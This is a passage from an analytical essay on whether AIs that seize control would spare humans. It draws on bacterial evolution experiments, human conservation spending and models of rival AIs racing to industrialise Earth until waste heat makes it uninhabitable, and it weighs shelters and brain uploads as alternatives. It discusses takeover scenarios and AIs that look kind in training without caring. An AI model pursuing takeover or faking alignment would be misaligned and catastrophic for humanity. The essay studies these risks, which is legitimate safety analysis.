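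An estimate of how strongly selection acts can be badly wrong even when the reasoning behind it is sound. An early model in *The selection-mutation-drift theory of synonymous codon usage* used the speed of protein synthesis to calculate how strongly selection should favour particular codons, and it predicted far more codon bias than *E. coli* shows. The share of resources that an AI devotes to humans may be an equally rough guide to how much slower the AI grows, particularly if diverting them affects a part of industry that everything else depends on.

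### Twelve populations that lost the ability to use ribose

Large bacterial populations don't always stop making proteins they don't need. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* examined *E. coli* growing on glucose and found that proteins with no detectable benefit made up 31% of all the protein the cells produced, or about 22% after correcting for genes that back one another up. That is a lot of waste for an organism in which selection can act on a fitness disadvantage of one in 100 million. The most likely explanation is that *E. coli* evolved in other environments, where many of these proteins are useful. If so, bacteria kept on glucose for long enough should start to lose them.

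The microbiologist Richard Lenski began an experiment of this kind in 1988. He started twelve populations from nearly identical *E. coli* cells and grew them in a liquid whose only usable food was glucose. Every day, the researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where it multiplies a hundredfold. They also freeze samples at intervals, so they can revive ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants.

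The original bacteria could also live on the sugar ribose. Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001), in *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations*, reported that all twelve populations lost this ability within 2,000 generations, or about 300 days. They isolated seven independent mutants that had lost it and found that each grew about 1% to 2% better on glucose than its parent. To check that the lost genes were responsible, they put the genes back into two of the mutants, which removed the advantage. They also deleted the genes from another strain by a different method, and it gained the advantage.

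The benefit is surprisingly large, because the deletions removed only a small group of neighbouring genes. By the energy calculation, a single *E. coli* gene rarely uses more than about a tenth of a percent of the cell's energy. Either the cells were making unusually large amounts of these proteins, or losing the genes helped in some way besides saving energy. Ilker and Hinczewski allow for the second possibility by dividing a trait's effect into a baseline part and an adaptive part.

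Cells also lost the ability to use ribose unusually often. A piece of mobile DNA next to the ribose genes can copy itself into new positions. When a second copy lands among the ribose genes, the cell's machinery can join the two copies and cut out everything between them. About five cells in 100,000 lost the ability this way in each generation. Mutation alone at that rate would have removed the ability from only about 10% of cells in 2,000 generations. If the mutants also had a growth advantage of 1% to 2%, a simple calculation predicts that they would make up 99% of a large population after 500 to 1,000 generations.

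If the mutation rate were a thousand times lower, the same calculation would give roughly 800 to 1,700 generations, still within the 2,000. In practice, the high rate probably mattered more than this suggests, because more useful mutations were spreading through the populations at the same time. Bacteria in this experiment don't exchange genes, so when a cell that can still use ribose acquires a much more useful mutation, its descendants replace all the other cells, including mutants that have lost the ability to use ribose. Those mutants then have to arise again among the descendants, and at a rate of five in 100,000 they soon do. *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper's doctoral dissertation (2000), lists linkage to more useful mutations as a third cause of the loss, alongside the high mutation rate and the growth advantage.

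The loss of the ribose genes shows how fast a trait can disappear when selection and mutation push in the same direction. Keeping the genes lowered fitness by at least ten million times the billionth in the factory example, and a built-in fault kept producing cells without them. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* describes a separate experiment with *E. coli* that ended in the same kind of deletion, so the result is not unique to Lenski's twelve flasks.

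### Decay without an advantage

After ten years, or about 20,000 generations, the bacteria seemed to have lost many other abilities for similar reasons. Cooper tested how well they could use 93 substances. Their range had narrowed, mostly early in the experiment, when useful mutations were spreading fastest. By then three populations had become *mutators*, which have faulty DNA repair and so mutate about 100 times as often as normal. The mutators had not lost many more abilities than the others, as they should have if random damage were the main cause. Cooper concluded that selection was the more important cause. Mutations that improved growth on glucose had made the cells worse at using other foods.

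Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, reached a different answer with a different method of measurement. The earlier tests recorded respiration in unshaken plates. When Leiby and Marx repeated them, the evolved bacteria appeared to have become worse even at using glucose, although they were known to have become better at it. Leiby and Marx then measured growth directly, in well-mixed liquid like that of the experiment. At 20,000 generations, the bacteria grew faster than their ancestors in 165 combinations of strain and food and slower in 99. At 50,000 generations, they grew faster in 119 and slower in 167.

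Most of the deterioration was in mutators, the populations with raised mutation rates. At 50,000 generations, populations with normal mutation rates still had more gains (80) than losses (52), while the mutators had 39 gains and 115 losses. Five of the seven mutator strains had become worse at growing on almost every alternative food. A loss that selection favoured should have appeared early and in most populations, as the loss of the ability to grow on ribose did. These losses came late and depended on the mutation rate, so Leiby and Marx attributed most of them to random damage in genes that the cells no longer needed.

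The damage was often partial. Many random mutations make proteins less stable without destroying them, and unstable proteins work better at lower temperatures. By 50,000 generations, mutators had lost the ability to grow on a particular food in 61 cases, and lowering the temperature from 37°C to 30°C restored growth in 35 of them. Leiby and Marx expected that the less a food's processing had in common with that of glucose, the more likely the bacteria were to lose the ability to use it, but they found almost no relationship.

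In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), a commentary published alongside the paper, Cooper described most of the changes early in the experiment as side effects of selection. The two accounts therefore partly cover different periods, since selection works quickly when a mutation brings a large advantage, while neutral damage takes time to build up. In *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (2016), Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues compared 264 complete genomes from the twelve populations and found both processes. In the populations with normal mutation rates, most of the mutations that had taken over were beneficial, while neutral ones accumulated at a steady rate.

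How long an unused trait lasts therefore depends on more than how much it reduces fitness. The ribose genes reduced fitness by 1% to 2%, broke often and were gone within 2,000 generations. Other unused abilities survived 50,000 generations in most populations with normal mutation rates but decayed in most of those with unusually high rates. Some bacteria can turn into spores, a dormant form that survives harsh conditions, and *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* cites models in which an unused ability to do this takes about 100 million generations to disappear by random damage alone. Population size also matters. Leiby and Marx note that random damage shows up much sooner in experiments that repeatedly shrink the population to very few cells.

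### Copying without errors

Software differs most from bacteria in how it is copied. After 40,000 generations, one of Lenski's mutator populations had 627 single-letter changes in its DNA, 513 of which altered a protein. A computer can copy a file 40,000 times without changing it if it checks each copy against the original. If an AI lineage reproduces by copying its weights in this way, it does not gradually lose its concern for humans through copying errors, as the mutators lost their unused abilities.

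Exact copying also stops new non-carers from appearing. All twelve populations began with cells that could use ribose, and if those cells had copied their DNA perfectly, all their descendants could still use it, however much the ability reduced their fitness. Likewise, if an AI population began with only carers, exact copying would keep them all carers. But AIs that have taken over may well include some that never cared about humans, and exact copying would preserve those lineages too. If non-carers held a tenth of all resources and carers had the same 1% to 2% disadvantage as cells with the ribose genes, the carers' share would fall from 90% to 1% in about 340 to 680 generations, even with no mutations.

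A lineage that always copies itself exactly cannot improve, however. Lenski's bacteria became about 70% better at competing for glucose in 20,000 generations, and all of that improvement began as copying errors. Mutators produce more harmful errors but also more useful ones. The LTEE, the website of Lenski's experiment, describes a population that became a mutator and later evolved a somewhat lower mutation rate. Halving a mutator's rate removes half of the harm but still leaves it producing useful mutations about 50 times as often as normal. Bacteria can't choose which genes mutate, so the errors that improve growth on glucose come with errors that damage other abilities.

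Competing AIs would also have to change to keep up, but they might be able to improve without also causing damage. An AI could alter one part of its successor and test whether the rest still worked as before. It could also keep old versions and go back to one if a goal had changed, which only the researchers can do for the bacteria. But comparing files would not reveal whether a newly trained system had the same goals as its maker. How often goals changed would then depend on how carefully each AI checked its successors.

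It is easier to check whether a successor still has the concern when the concern is in use. The bacteria never encountered most of the foods on which Leiby and Marx tested them, so a cell with damaged genes for those foods grew as well as its neighbours. An AI that follows the strategy-stealing plan, competing now and helping humans later, would leave its concern similarly unused. Until the time came to help, a successor that had lost the concern would behave the same as one that still had it. An AI that was already feeding people would be more likely to notice the loss, because a successor without the concern would probably stop feeding them.

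## Human kindness to weaker creatures

Humans actually have a concern for weaker creatures, which a bacterial gene can only stand in for. In his 2023 comment, Christiano wrote that people would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. He meant that people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, rather than liking how cows look, and won't kill them for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. He gave no figures for what people spend.

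### What humans spend on nature

The closest thing to a measurement of human kindness to weaker creatures is spending on conservation. Governments spent $82.2 billion in 2023 on protecting biodiversity and landscapes in their own countries, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*. IISD, a sustainability think tank, equates $571 billion with 0.5% of world output, which implies a total of about $114 trillion. The governments' spending was therefore about 0.07% of world output, or 720 millionths.

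Not all of this spending is kindness, since people enjoy parks and forests protect towns from floods. UNEP's wider total of $220 billion, about 1,900 millionths of world output, is a worse measure of kindness, because it includes sustainable farming and wastewater treatment and by definition covers only projects that also benefit people. The sums are approximate, since UNEP counts a fixed share of each government budget category, the same for every country. But only one dollar in every 720 of the $82.2 billion has to be spent for the creatures' sake to reach Christiano's millionth. Money spent abroad is a stricter measure, because the donors mostly don't use the parks it funds. About $1.1 billion of development finance went to biodiversity projects in 2023, which is still about ten millionths of world output.

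Conservation also differs from the kindness Christiano defined. One participant in the debate observed that humans do a lot to protect endangered species but almost nothing to give individual animals what they want. However, the figures exclude animal shelters and the extra that some people pay for meat from animals that had better lives. Christiano's estimate is probably right by a wide margin.

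In the same year, $7.3 trillion went into activities that directly damage nature, about 89 times what governments spent on protecting biodiversity and landscapes. Human concern for wildlife has lasted, but UNEP cites a figure from the conservation charity WWF of a 73% loss of wildlife populations since 1970.

### Money and children

Selection acts on how many descendants people leave, which wealth predicts poorly. A household that gives $50 to a wildlife charity rarely has fewer children as a result, whereas a bacterium that makes a useless protein tends to leave fewer offspring. People in rich countries, who can most easily afford to give, also tend to have the fewest children.

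Taxes weaken the link further. About 90% of the $220 billion is public money, and a taxpayer who cares nothing for wildlife pays as much towards the national parks as an equally rich neighbour who loves them, so the tax creates no difference between them for selection to act on. Conservation on this scale is also recent. The first national parks date from the 1870s, about six generations ago. Even if spending 0.07% of income meant having 0.07% fewer children, six generations would reduce the ratio of people who care about wildlife to people who don't by less than half a percent.

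Food is a better measure for most of human history. Someone who lives for 60 years on 2,000 kilocalories a day eats about 44 million kilocalories. A millionth of that is half an apple, a ten-thousandth is about two days' food, and 1% is about seven months' food. Food is still only a rough guide to lost offspring, since giving some away after a good hunt might make no difference, while giving away the same amount in a famine could lead to a child's death.

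### What chance and time predict

*Inferring Effective Population Size and Divergence Time in the Lithuanian Population* notes in its introduction that the long-run effective population size of humans is around 10,000. This is far below the more than eight billion people alive today because nearly all human population growth is recent, and small populations in the past weigh heavily in a long-run average. A population that spends nine generations at a million and one at a thousand undergoes about as much genetic drift as a steady population of 9,900.

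Effective population size has also varied with time and place. Ancient genomes in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* indicate an effective size of up to about 30,000 some 200,000 years ago. Using genomes of living people, *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* estimates that the ancestors of Europeans and Asians later fell to 9% and 8% of their earlier peak, while the Khoisan of southern Africa fell only to 74%. Single groups of African foragers today have effective sizes of roughly 500 to 1,500, according to *Ancient DNA and deep population structure in sub-Saharan African foragers*. Because people often find partners outside their own group, the larger figures are a better guide to the fate of a trait in the whole species.

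The table gives *Ns* for a kindness that lowers the number of offspring by a millionth and for one that lowers it by 0.072%, the share of world output that governments spend on protecting biodiversity and landscapes. A kindness is effectively neutral where *Ns* is far below 1.

| Effective population size | *Ns* at a cost of a millionth | *Ns* at a cost of 0.072% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one forager group) | 0.001 | 0.7 |
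| 10,000 (humans, long run) | 0.01 | 7 |
| 30,000 (high estimate for early humans) | 0.03 | 22 |
| 1 billion (for comparison) | 1,000 | 720,000 |

A kindness that reduces people's offspring by a millionth is effectively neutral on every estimate for humans. If half of an early population had such a kindness, its chance of spreading to everyone was just under 50%, compared with exactly 50% for a trait that didn't affect the number of offspring. A reduction of 0.072% is not neutral. If people had always given up that share of their offspring for the sake of animals, selection would have had a good chance of removing the habit, given enough time.

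However, selection would not have had time to eliminate the kindness with the smaller fitness disadvantage. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or about 12,000 generations of 25 years. Over that period, a fitness disadvantage of one millionth reduces the odds of carers to non-carers by about 1.2%. The carers would need around nine million generations, or 230 million years, to fall from 99% of the population to 1%. A larger population would not have changed this.

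Theory therefore predicts that a kindness requiring very little sacrifice would survive in humans. Its survival barely tests what selection would do to a similar concern among billions of independent AI lineages over billions of generations. This doesn't undermine Christiano's use of the example, because he offered humans as evidence that kindness can arise in an intelligent mind.

### Kindness that costs more

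The two tests happen to give nearly the same limit for humans, a sacrifice of about one part in 10,000, or two days' food in a lifetime. Many people give up much more than that for strangers and animals. A disposition that actually reduced offspring by 1% would have fallen from 99% to 1% of the population in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years. Such kindness must therefore either have reduced people's descendants by less than the food or effort suggests, or brought them something in return.

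The obvious ways kindness can benefit a kind person are through reputation and reciprocity. If people prefer to marry, trade and hunt with those they have seen being kind, a kind person may gain more than they lose by it. Neighbours often return favours, and even animals can return some kinds of care, as dogs do by guarding a camp.

Other animals can also trigger the instinct to care for kin. Suppose an instinct to protect anything that looks like a baby raises the number of surviving children by 2%, but also leads people to waste 0.1% of their reproductive effort on puppies. Both the instinct and the waste would spread. Selection could remove the waste only if a more discriminating version of the instinct appeared, and that version would have an advantage of only 0.1%. In a population of 10,000 its *Ns* is 10, so selection would usually favour it, but only once it was common enough to escape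 early loss by chance.

Christiano was wary of such stories, calling them mostly ungrounded evolutionary psychology. He pointed out that humans can tell relatives from unrelated weak creatures, and weak creatures from powerful ones, and still care a little about all of them. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that might have made people kind. In Christiano's summary, people needed to trade favours, could not keep exact track of favours and kinship, used empathy to predict one another, and usually had allies nearby. Yudkowsky concluded that other minds would be unlikely to follow the same path, and that AIs almost certainly would not. Christiano concluded nearly the opposite. He argued that if ten separate accidents each add some kindness, other kinds of mind will probably have some accidents of their own, and the total kindness should vary less than if it depended on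 a single accident.

The two views can't both be fully right, but their disagreement is about how often kindness arises. Whether kindness survives competition depends on whether AIs would benefit from it in anything like the way humans do. Reputation could help an AI that cares about humans if other AIs took its kindness as a sign of how it would treat them if they became weak. But an AI that could inspect a rival's code might not need such an indirect sign, and the reputational benefit would then disappear.

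### Whether humans count as kind

Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay five dollars for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if he could spend the money satisfying them in a way that also taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He expects that humans who met a young alien species would teach it friendship rather than give it what it wanted. On this view, human concern for other creatures is mixed with opinions about what those creatures should become, so a tiny budget for their preferences may be spent on something similar that the giver likes better.

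Soares and Yudkowsky suggest on the If Anyone Builds It website that even people who want to conserve nature might, if they could, remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI with a similar fondness for humans might preserve them in an altered form.

Christiano replied that if the creatures disliked the proposed help, ordinary people would try a different kind of help. Most would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to die, and leave them alive. Some utilitarians might not, but he thought them unusual. Another commenter added that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species by helping it could leave it alone. Soares still worried that creatures might agree to each step of a change and end up as something they would never have chosen to be. But he moved a little towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them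 in some direction it preferred, and he put the chance of that at one in a thousand or more. Editing mosquitoes is weak evidence against Christiano, because people would be doing it partly for other animals and their own children.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares discusses horses, which outlived their economic usefulness because some people enjoy having them around. He accepts that an AI with a comparable liking for humans would spare them, unless it preferred what it could build from their bodies.

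Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the concern would survive careful thought. He compared the wishes of existing weak creatures to the wishes of sky gods, which mattered to people until they understood the world better and stopped thinking in those terms. Christiano did not believe that humans, given time to reflect, would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing creatures, and Greenblatt also found this implausible. A loss of kindness through reflection would not depend on competition.

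A different objection is that humans are often not kind. One commenter contrasted St Francis, who preached to animals, with Spinoza, who dismissed their suffering, and Gandhi with Hitler, whom millions of ordinary people followed. Groups of humans have often shown no concern for animals or for people outside the group. The same commenter asked how many of a person's children would have to face starvation before that person killed a dog for meat. Another commenter replied that starving people will not spare an animal, but rich people create nature reserves.

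These examples fit a concern that depends on how much people have to spare, and AIs in an all-out race might be more like the hungry family than the rich landowner. The examples also show that the range of creatures people care about can change within a few generations, far faster than genes could spread. The numbers for genetic selection apply at most to an inherited capacity for kindness, while culture largely determines who benefits from it. Christiano considered the possibility that human kindness comes mainly from moral norms and that AIs would have no similar culture. He answered that this kindness reaches creatures that never took part in the culture, so the lack of a shared culture doesn't settle how AIs would treat humans.

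All of this evidence comes from a single species. Critics compare the inference to painting a target around a bullet hole, since any species could mistake its own quirks for common ones. Christiano thought the objection would be fair if he had predicted that AIs would enjoy art. But he argued that any species about to build a powerful AI would have reason to ask whether the AI would be kind, so he had not chosen the question to suit humans.

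### Selection after intelligence

Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent. Had it kept shaping them as they became smarter, they might eventually have become less kind, because someone clever enough to work out when kindness will benefit them can be kind only in those cases. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable.

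He thought the argument works only if the shaping process puts kindness at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage also matters. If the disadvantageous part of human kindness had reduced people's number of offspring by 1%, another 23,000 years of selection could have removed most of it, but this would have taken 230 million years if the reduction had been one millionth.

Training can change a system much faster than that, but it need not work against kindness. Christiano noted that AI systems learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and that being kind to humans is a very good strategy for them during training. If they pick up some kindness from human writing, humans are the source of the trait as well as an example of a kind species. A participant in the later LessWrong discussion expected models trained on human text to start with roughly the human range of kindness, which further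 training could raise or lower. Another disagreed, arguing that a model can produce kind-looking text without any preference for being kind. If that is right, doing well in training that rewards the appearance of kindness would be weak evidence of what a system would spend on humans once its developers no longer controlled it.

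## Rival AIs racing to industrialise Earth

After a takeover, sparing humans would put an AI at the greatest disadvantage while it and its rivals were still building up industry on Earth. Factories, mines and power stations would share the planet with people, and growing as fast as possible would eventually make it too hot for humans to live on. An AI with a residual concern for humans would have to give up some growth early in the race, when falling behind would do it the most harm.

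### How industry heats the planet

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, though at present this heat hardly matters. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19,000 gigawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. Waste heat would reach 1% of this after energy use had doubled six times, a 64-fold increase, which would take about 250 years at the 2025 growth rate of 1.7%.

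An automated economy could get there much sooner. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving calculates how fast industry could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. People now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Automated industry could manufacture its own workers, and Binder finds that its output would double roughly every year without any new technology. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again, so six doublings might take ten years. AIs that invented better production methods could go faster.

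A planet loses heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. So if waste heat equals a share *q* of the sunlight the planet absorbs, its surface temperature rises by a factor of (1 + *q*)^¼. The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam derive this in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) from a simple balance between incoming and outgoing energy. For the Earth, at about 288 kelvin (15°C), waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight means 0.7°C of warming.

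| Doublings of present energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 8 | 4% | 2.8°C |
| 9 | 8% | 5.6°C |
| 10 | 16% | 11°C |
| 12 | 64% | 38°C |

Even the first row's 1% of absorbed sunlight is nearly as much extra heat as all the greenhouse gases that humans have added to the air now trap. With yearly doubling, the later rows follow quickly, and warming reaches 12°C about a year after it reaches 6°C. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6°C might be enough to make life collapse across the planet, and that 12°C would make large parts of it uninhabitable for humans. At around 42°C of warming, the planet could start losing its water to space.

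These temperatures are probably too low. The formula leaves out changes that the warming itself would cause in the atmosphere. For industrial regions it gave 0.36°C, while a detailed climate model gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula also ignores carbon dioxide. If the AIs burned coal and gas, the climate would become dangerous well before the ninth doubling.

Solar power would postpone each row of the table by less than two doublings. Panels on the ground use sunlight that mostly would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add heat only because they are darker than the surface they cover. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfect black panels add about 30% as much heat as a nuclear plant supplying the same energy. Panels also take up land, and people could not farm underneath them. If the air blocked no sunlight and panels turned a fifth of it into electricity, meeting the world's energy use would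 take about an eighth of all land after six doublings and nearly all of it after nine.

An AI that wanted people to live would therefore have to stop growing on Earth, move its growth into space, or shelter people from the heat. Stopping achieves little if its rivals carry on, because they all share one atmosphere. If carers owned nine tenths of the world's industry and shut down their entire share, the remaining tenth would need only 3.3 doublings to produce as much heat as the whole had. The carers would have given up the race to gain humans a little over three years.

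### What a month costs

Greenblatt estimates that humans would slow an AI down by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable enough for humans to survive would slow an AI by "more like a month than a year". He also said that another commenter's very rough estimate of a month seemed about right.

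None of them published a calculation, and the answer depends on how fast the AIs are growing. Christiano noted that people who expect an extremely abrupt takeoff should think in hours or days, though he found that view implausible. If the delay came from industrial work, such as building shelters, it would shrink as industry sped up. Moving people would be harder to speed up. Sheltering eight billion people in a month would mean moving more than 260 million a day.

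If an AI with no rivals delays its expansion into space by a month, it loses the galaxies that move out of reach in that time. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a spacecraft that leaves next year will be unable to reach some galaxies that it could reach if it left today. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) finds that the reachable region holds about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or three galaxies. The fraction lost each year is almost the same for any spacecraft travelling at more than 2% of the speed of light. These figures assume that cosmologists' standard model is right about the accelerating expansion, which Ord says is not settled.

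A sole ruler that delays by a month therefore loses about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever have. That is still a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars, and the commenter who compared the choice to buying peaches and apples would expect many AIs to prefer the stars. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could accept sixty such delays. Ord adds that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in five billion faster.

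An AI loses far more from a month's delay when it has rivals. If output doubles every year, an AI that falls a month behind has 5.6% less output than an otherwise identical rival for as long as both grow at the same rate. The gap is 50% if output doubles every month, and about 3% if it doubles roughly every two years, which is Binder's estimate for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. The 5.6% loss is more than three billion times the share that the sole ruler loses through the same delay.

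Christiano argued, without calculating the effect, that developing a few days sooner hardly changes what AIs as a whole will eventually own but can give one AI a much larger share. He thought that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely reason would be conflict between powerful AIs that had to develop fast or take resources from humans to win.

### Earth, shelters or scans

An AI could keep humans in existence without preserving the Earth. In Redwood Research's notes and the comments beneath them, Greenblatt discusses three options. Preserving the Earth would take the most resources, though he expects it to take less than a billionth of what the AIs would eventually have. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boils the oceans would take less. Keeping them only as *uploads*, meaning scans of their brains that a computer could run, might take around a trillionth.

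The table puts his delays at the two prices. The last column assumes that output doubles every year.

| What the AI keeps | Delay | Loss to a sole ruler | Output behind a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment, with more of the growth in space | Probably under a year, and under three years | 1 part in 5 billion for a one-year delay | 50% for one year, 88% for three |
| People, in shelters | Probably under a month | 1 part in 60 billion | 6% |
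| Scans of people's brains | About two days, if a trillionth is right | 1 part in a trillion | 0.3% |

The two-day figure comes from dividing Greenblatt's trillionth by Ord's yearly loss, and Greenblatt may not stand by it. A commenter found it implausible that keeping people alive for generations could take only a thousand times as much as storing them. Greenblatt replied that almost all of the loss comes from the delay at the start, when the AI must round people up and either house or scan them, and that housing and scanning seem to cause comparable delays. Whatever humans use later is tiny by comparison. The reachable galaxies contain roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars, so giving people a star of their own would take a far smaller share than a month's delay.

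Each option also has a part that an AI can put off until the race is over and a part that it cannot.

**The Earth.** Almost all of the work of protecting the Earth has to happen during the race. Afterwards, an AI might be able to cool the planet, refill the seas and regrow forests from stored samples, but it could not bring back the people who had died or most of the lost species. This is the only one of the three options in which human life continues in anything like its present form, with farms, wild animals and the chance to go outside. It is also the option that an AI that cares about humans cannot secure alone, since its rivals can ruin the climate for everyone.

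**Shelters.** An AI can delay building shelters for a while. Greenblatt suggested that it could grow at full speed until it had enough industry to build them, pause if necessary while it moved people in, and then finish the expansion. Waiting greatly reduces the share of energy the shelters would use. Suppose each person needs 10 kilowatts, about four times present energy use per head, mainly to grow food under lamps. Eight billion people would then need about four times the world's present energy supply. After six doublings of energy use, this would be about 6% of the total, and after ten it would be 0.4%. But the tenth doubling is also when the heat becomes deadly over much of the Earth, so an AI that waited for the lower figure would have very little margin. If output doubled every month, the tenth doubling would come four months after the sixth.

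Shelters could keep people alive with their families and memories, but those people would have lost nearly everything outside. They would depend on a machine for air, food and cooling, with no way to leave or bargain. Better housing can wait, because it takes only a trivial share of the AI's resources once the AI is rich.

The AI would have to scan a person's brain, or preserve it well enough to scan later, before the person decays, but it could then wait as long as it likes before running the scan. Nobody has the necessary technology today. A person whose body dies in the process might regard the copy as themselves or as someone else, and philosophers disagree about which is right. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person didn't consent to it and would not be fine with it on reflection. He agreed with a commenter that a scan that is never run is also a death, but he expected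 running uploads to take so few resources that any motive at all would be enough.

Other commenters were less comfortable with this. One expected that an AI might manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a poor life in a shelter and a much richer life as an upload, and thought choosing the upload would be ambiguous consent at best. Another thought many people, including religious people, would find being uploaded more frightening than an ordinary death. An AI with a slight concern for humans might believe it had spared people by storing them all, though most of them would say it had killed them.

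### Whether a carer would pay

Strategy-stealing, in which an AI competes now and helps humans later, works for help that can wait, but not for getting people out of the heat in time.

An AI with no rivals could devote its entire output to humans for a month and lose only one part in 60 billion of what it will eventually own. An AI with rivals cannot count on the same future, because using output to help humans now may reduce its final share. If that share is proportional to its output, the AI can only accept a delay that lowers its output by no more than the fraction it is willing to give up. When output doubles every year, that delay is about half a day for an AI willing to give up a thousandth, and about a twentieth of a second for one willing to give up a billionth.

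It could instead spend a fixed share of its current output on saving as many people as that would support. After ten doublings, a billionth of industry would supply 10 kilowatts each to about 1,900 people, and a thousandth would supply nearly two billion. A very small concern might therefore prevent extinction and still let more than 99.9999% of people die, which is one reason to distinguish extinction from mass death when reading estimates.

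In most of these cases the AI keeps its concern but doesn't act on it, because acting would take millions of times more resources than the AI would give up for humans. Competition doesn't select against a concern that never affects what an AI does, so the race would kill humans without changing how many AIs cared about them.

### One round and few competitors

For carers that do accept a delay, the time test gives an unusual result, because there are few generations but the selection coefficient in one of them is very large. If output doubles yearly, a one-month delay lowers the ratio of the carers' resources to their rivals' by 5.6%, as much as a disadvantage of one billionth per generation would over about 58 million generations. Carers that began with half of all resources would still hold 48.6% after that delay, or a third if output doubled monthly. If preserving the Earth delayed them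 by three years, they would hold 11% with yearly doubling.

The loss also happens only once. Carers would have to fall a month behind about 160 times to go from 99% of resources to 1%, and growth on Earth could not continue for that many rounds. People would be in serious danger from about the ninth doubling, and the simple formula brings the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water between the thirteenth and fourteenth. By then non-carers would struggle to keep their own machines cool and would have their own reasons to build elsewhere. Concern for people would therefore hold back carers on Earth, but not non-carers, for perhaps four or five doublings.

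Chance could easily matter more than a one-month delay. The AIs might descend from a handful of models, and with ten equal lineages, chance typically moves the carers' share by 16 percentage points in a generation. The delay lowers it by only 1.4 points, and it would take about 1,200 independent lineages to make the effect of chance that small. With monthly doubling, the delay lowers the share by 17 points, about as much as chance typically moves it with ten lineages.

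The danger to carers comes from a race that turns a lead into total victory. Binder points out that military power rests on industrial capacity, and that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. That might well let one side destroy or absorb the other. A one-month head start in the same economy means only 6% more production, which is less decisive. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to humans, two rivals' outputs typically end up a factor of two apart (a standard deviation of one doubling), and the larger takes everything. A carer that is a month behind then wins 47% of the time with yearly doubling and 16% of the time with monthly doubling. If the rivals' outputs typically differ by only 10%, the carer's chance with yearly doubling falls to 27%.

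A single round could eliminate the concern from every surviving AI, but only if growth is extremely fast, the contenders are almost equal, or the AIs that care about humans insist on saving the whole Earth and not only the people on it. All three conditions are possible. Under the usual estimates of a month and of yearly doubling, the concern would more likely survive this stage, either by luck or because it didn't affect what the AIs did.

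### Making it cheaper

An AI that built its industry in space would give up less to keep the Earth habitable, because heat released there doesn't warm the Earth. Material is also easier to launch from the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, which have weaker gravity and almost no air. Getting a kilogram clear of the Earth takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with 9 from Mercury and less than 3 from the Moon. The commenter whose estimate Christiano agreed with had in mind an AI that would leave the Earth alone and build solar collectors around the Sun out of those smaller bodies.

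Industry in space starts from nothing. If an AI that cared about humans had moved only a millionth of its factories off the Earth when it stopped growing there, it would need 20 doublings to get back to the same size. To be only three years behind with yearly doubling, it would need an eighth of its industry in space already. It would therefore have to start shipping factories before heat became a problem, and it would fall behind while doing so if factories on Earth grew faster. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes suspected that starting from the Moon and Mercury would bring delays that are hard to avoid. Greenblatt's upper limit of three years allows for some delay of this kind, and he thought even three years would lose a patient AI only a tiny fraction of its resources. But if that AI had rivals, a three-year delay with yearly doubling would lose it seven eighths of its output.

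An agreement among the rivals would reduce the loss much further. If they all accepted the same month's delay, none would fall behind, and each would lose only its share of the quarter of a galaxy. An agreement to limit heat on Earth would be fairly easy to monitor, because satellites would detect the heat from industry that large. It would need to last only until growth had moved into space. If AIs that cared about humans could not persuade the others, they might be able to force them, but a war on Earth would itself endanger the people there.

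Binder's discussion of human governments gives a reason to doubt that rival AIs could agree to stop. If one American state bans the robots, factories move to the next, and if the United States gives them up while China does not, China soon has a far larger industrial base. Two countries that agreed to stop would still have to prevent all the others from starting, and the temptation would grow with each doubling. AIs might be better than governments at making binding agreements, but they would have less time. If industry doubled every month, the Earth would be about 38°C hotter after a year of talks.

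### How the parties judge the odds

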